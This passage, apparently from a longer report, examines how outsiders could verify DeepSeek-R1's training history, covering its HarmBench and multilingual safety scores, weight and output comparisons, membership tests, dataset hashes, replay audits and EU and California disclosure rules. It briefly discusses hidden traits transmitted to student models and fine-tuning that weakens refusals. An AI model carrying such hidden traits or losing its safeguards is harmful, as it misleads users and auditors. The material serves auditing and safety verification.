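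DeepSeek also scored R1's answers with the chain of thought hidden, which raised its HarmBench score to 58.0. So the chain of thought accounts for 23 of the 32 points between R1 and V3. For a user who sees only the final answer, R1 would be much closer to V3.

DeepSeek attributes R1's low score to requests for copyrighted material, such as song lyrics, and says R1 does well in other areas. DeepSeek's own 1,120-question test suggests a wider problem. These are the shares of unsafe answers without the filter.

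| Subject of the questions | DeepSeek-V3 (percent) | R1 (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and prejudice | 20.3 | 19.7 |
| Illegal and criminal behavior | 17.3 | 28.9 |
| Harm to people, including their privacy and finances | 17.5 | 32.5 |
| Moral and ethical issues | 13.1 | 16.9 |

DeepSeek writes that R1 handles questions about illegal behavior "exceptionally well", but this claim applies to DeepSeek's own service, which includes a filter, and not to the weights that other people download. With the filter, 6.6 percent of R1's answers in that category are unsafe, the second-lowest share in the comparison after V3 with the same filter. Without it, R1 has the highest unsafe share of all the models DeepSeek tested.

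V3's safety advantage over R1 in Chinese and English mostly disappears across a larger group of languages, perhaps because V3's safety training was mainly in those two. DeepSeek tested both models in 50 languages, giving five points for a safe answer, four for a refusal and none for an unsafe answer. Without the filter, V3 got 75.3 percent of the possible points and R1 got 74.2. The same scoring gives about 81 percent for V3 and 74 percent for R1 on the Chinese and English test.

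V3 and R1 started from the same base model, so the differences between them must come from later training. If R1 gives more unsafe answers than V3, R1's training may have added unsafe behavior, or V3's may have removed more of it. Outsiders can also test R1-Zero, which was trained without cold-start examples or a safety reward. If R1-Zero gave far more unsafe answers than R1, this would suggest that the later stages made R1 safer, but identifying which stage did so would require testing the intermediate checkpoints, Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3.

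Outsiders can also compare a student with the model it started from. The largest student started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained for safety. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* that this student was less safe than the Llama model. It must have become less safe during DeepSeek's fine-tuning, because it had no other training after Meta's.

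Qi and colleagues found earlier that fine-tuning a safe model on ordinary, harmless examples can weaken its refusals, so the loss of safety doesn't show that the examples contained harmful material. A fair control would be a second copy of the same Llama model, fine-tuned on equally long reasoning text from an unrelated model. If that copy lost as much safety, the cause would be the fine-tuning rather than something particular to DeepSeek's text.

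### What comparing weights can show

The weight comparison that works for the students is also the easiest test for the large models. An outsider takes the corresponding weight matrix from each model and calculates their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. One expert matrix in V3-Base has about 14.7 million numbers. Two unrelated matrices of that size would typically have a similarity within 0.0003 of zero, so a value near 1 could not be a coincidence.

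Comparing the models' weights can support the claim that R1-Zero, R1 and DeepSeek-V3 all descend from V3-Base, but it can't detect a model that contributed only training text. If the responses attributed to Dev2 had come from another model, R1's weights would still closely resemble V3-Base's.

A more ambitious version compares how training changed the weights of R1 and R1-Zero. Subtracting V3-Base's weights from each model's weights gives the total change. If the two changes point in similar directions, this would fit DeepSeek's account that R1-Zero's text shaped R1. But both models also trained on mathematics and code, which could push their weights in similar directions even if R1 never trained on R1-Zero's text. DeepSeek also released the weights in an 8-bit format, so rounding may hide many of the smallest changes.

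*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh et al., 2026) proposes the weight lens, a method that looks for a hidden trait in the weights of a single trained model. It identified the trait of nearly every student model tested. The method could eventually help outsiders examine R1 without its training data. But each of those students had picked up a known trait from number sequences, whereas R1 differs from V3-Base in many ways and nobody has a list of traits to check for.

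### Testing outputs and candidate training text

Outsiders can also compare models' outputs. They give a suspected parent, its suspected child and several unrelated models the same 1,000 unfinished sentences, then count how often each of the other models predicts the same next token as the child. Suppose the suspected parent matches the child 64 percent of the time and the closest unrelated model 52 percent. That difference is more than five standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

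In R1's case, common ancestry is a better explanation for agreement with V3. Both models came from V3-Base, so they would agree unusually often even if V3 had written none of R1's training text. The test should work better for the students, because the Qwen and Llama models they were built from are available as controls. However, testers would have to use R1 in place of Dev2, and a match wouldn't show which of the two had written the examples.

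Membership tests check whether a model was trained on a particular text. A model usually assigns higher probability to text from its training set than to similar text outside it. The comparison text has to match closely in subject, length and style, or the test may only detect that one text is easier to predict than the other.

The main obstacle is that DeepSeek has published only three examples that outsiders could test. A single example often gives a weak signal, but the signal grows with the square root of the number of examples. If training raises an example's score by a tenth of the normal variation between examples, the average of three examples stands out by only 0.17 standard errors, while the average of 1,000 would stand out by 3.2. DeepSeek's two to three passes through the data may have had a larger effect than this, but three examples could at best show that a model had trained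 on those three, and could not confirm the contents of the other 804,742.

### Proof that a training set produced a model

The methods above work without DeepSeek's help. With its help, outsiders could get much closer to proof.

The first step is for DeepSeek to publish a hash of the fine-tuning set. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing one letter of the file changes the code completely, and nobody can practically construct a different file with the same code. Publishing the hash would reveal none of the text, but DeepSeek could not later swap in a cleaner dataset when someone asked to see the original. If DeepSeek arranged the hashes of the individual examples in a tree, it could also reveal one example and use only about 20 other hashes to prove that the example belonged to the set.

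A hash alone doesn't show that DeepSeek trained on the file. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to check this. The developer keeps the training data, the code and a series of checkpoints. A verifier picks some intervals between checkpoints, repeats the training there and sees whether the result is close to the next saved checkpoint. The two won't match exactly, because rounding errors in GPU calculations can vary from run to run.

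The verifier can check a random sample of intervals instead of repeating the whole run. If a developer had faked 5 percent of the intervals, checking 60 at random would catch at least one fake about 95 percent of the time, since 1 − 0.95^60 is 0.954. A developer who altered only one interval among thousands would probably escape detection.

Replaying 5 percent of the step from V3-Base to Dev3, which took an estimated 1,600 to 2,300 GPU-hours, would take 80 to 115 GPU-hours, or $160 to $230 at the rental price DeepSeek assumes. Replaying 1 percent of R1-Zero's run would cost about $2,000. For RL, the verifier would also need the logged responses and rewards, because sampling again would produce different text.

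Replay would also test DeepSeek's claim that it restarted from V3-Base. Replaying the first interval from the released V3-Base weights would have to produce the first saved checkpoint. An auditor could run the same test at the start of R1-Zero's run to check that no SFT came before RL.

Even a perfect replay wouldn't show where the training text came from. DeepSeek could label an example as Dev2's when it came from another company's model. If auditors had Dev2, they could calculate how probable the example's text is under Dev2 and under other candidate models. Small differences add up over a long response. If Dev2 made each token just 5 percent more probable on average than another model did, a 6,000-token response would be about 10^127 times as probable under Dev2. The result would be much less clear for text that people or V3 had edited, and the test can't identify a source that the auditors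 don't include.

### What DeepSeek could disclose

Each remaining gap needs a different disclosure. DeepSeek could give the most sensitive material to an independent auditor instead of publishing it.

| Open question | Useful disclosure | Check it allows | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did R1-Zero train without SFT? | Early checkpoints, problems, responses and rewards | Replay from V3-Base | Reveals the RL problems and training code |
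| Did Dev2 write the reasoning examples? | Dev2's weights and a label naming the generator of each example | Probability of each example under Dev2 and other models | Releases a model with no safety RL |
| Did DeepSeek restart from V3-Base? | Checkpoints from the SFT run, with the data in order | Replay from V3-Base | Reveals the fine-tuning set to the verifier |
| Did other companies' outputs enter the set? | A hash of the whole set, then random examples | Search for copied text and false labels | Possible copyright or privacy problems |
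| Which stage changed R1's safety? | Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3 | The same safety tests on every checkpoint | Makes less safe models available |

A random sample can reveal a lot about the full dataset. Suppose DeepSeek publishes the hash, a public lottery then selects 1,000 examples, and none contains text from another company's model. If auditors can recognise such text, they can say with 95 percent confidence that it appears in fewer than 0.3 percent of all the examples, which still allows for about 2,400. DeepSeek must publish the hash before the lottery, because a company that chooses its own samples can leave out the embarrassing ones.

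Storage is a minor expense. At one byte per parameter, the three missing checkpoints would take up about two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. At four bytes per token, the 4.31 billion tokens of fine-tuning text would add about 17 gigabytes.

Commercial secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold the examples, since they would help competitors train their own reasoning models. But large datasets of R1's outputs are already public, so the original set would help competitors less now than it would have in January 2025. The problem collections may be harder to release, because DeepSeek may not own the rights to them.

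### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, including open-weight ones, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template for this summary, issued in July 2025, has a section on synthetic data where the company describes the models that generated it. For R1, that section should cover V3 and the unreleased checkpoints.

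R1 was already on the market when the duty took effect on August 2, 2025, so its deadline is August 2, 2027. DeepSeek has already disclosed most of what the synthetic-data section would require for R1. The rule could bring more disclosure about V3, because DeepSeek hasn't said which internal R1 model supplied V3's reasoning data.

California's training-data law, AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to state whether they used synthetic data, but not which model generated it.

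Neither law requires a company to publish hashes, random samples or intermediate checkpoints, or to label each example with the model that generated it. DeepSeek could comply with both laws and outsiders still couldn't check that Dev2 generated the examples used to train R1's reasoning.
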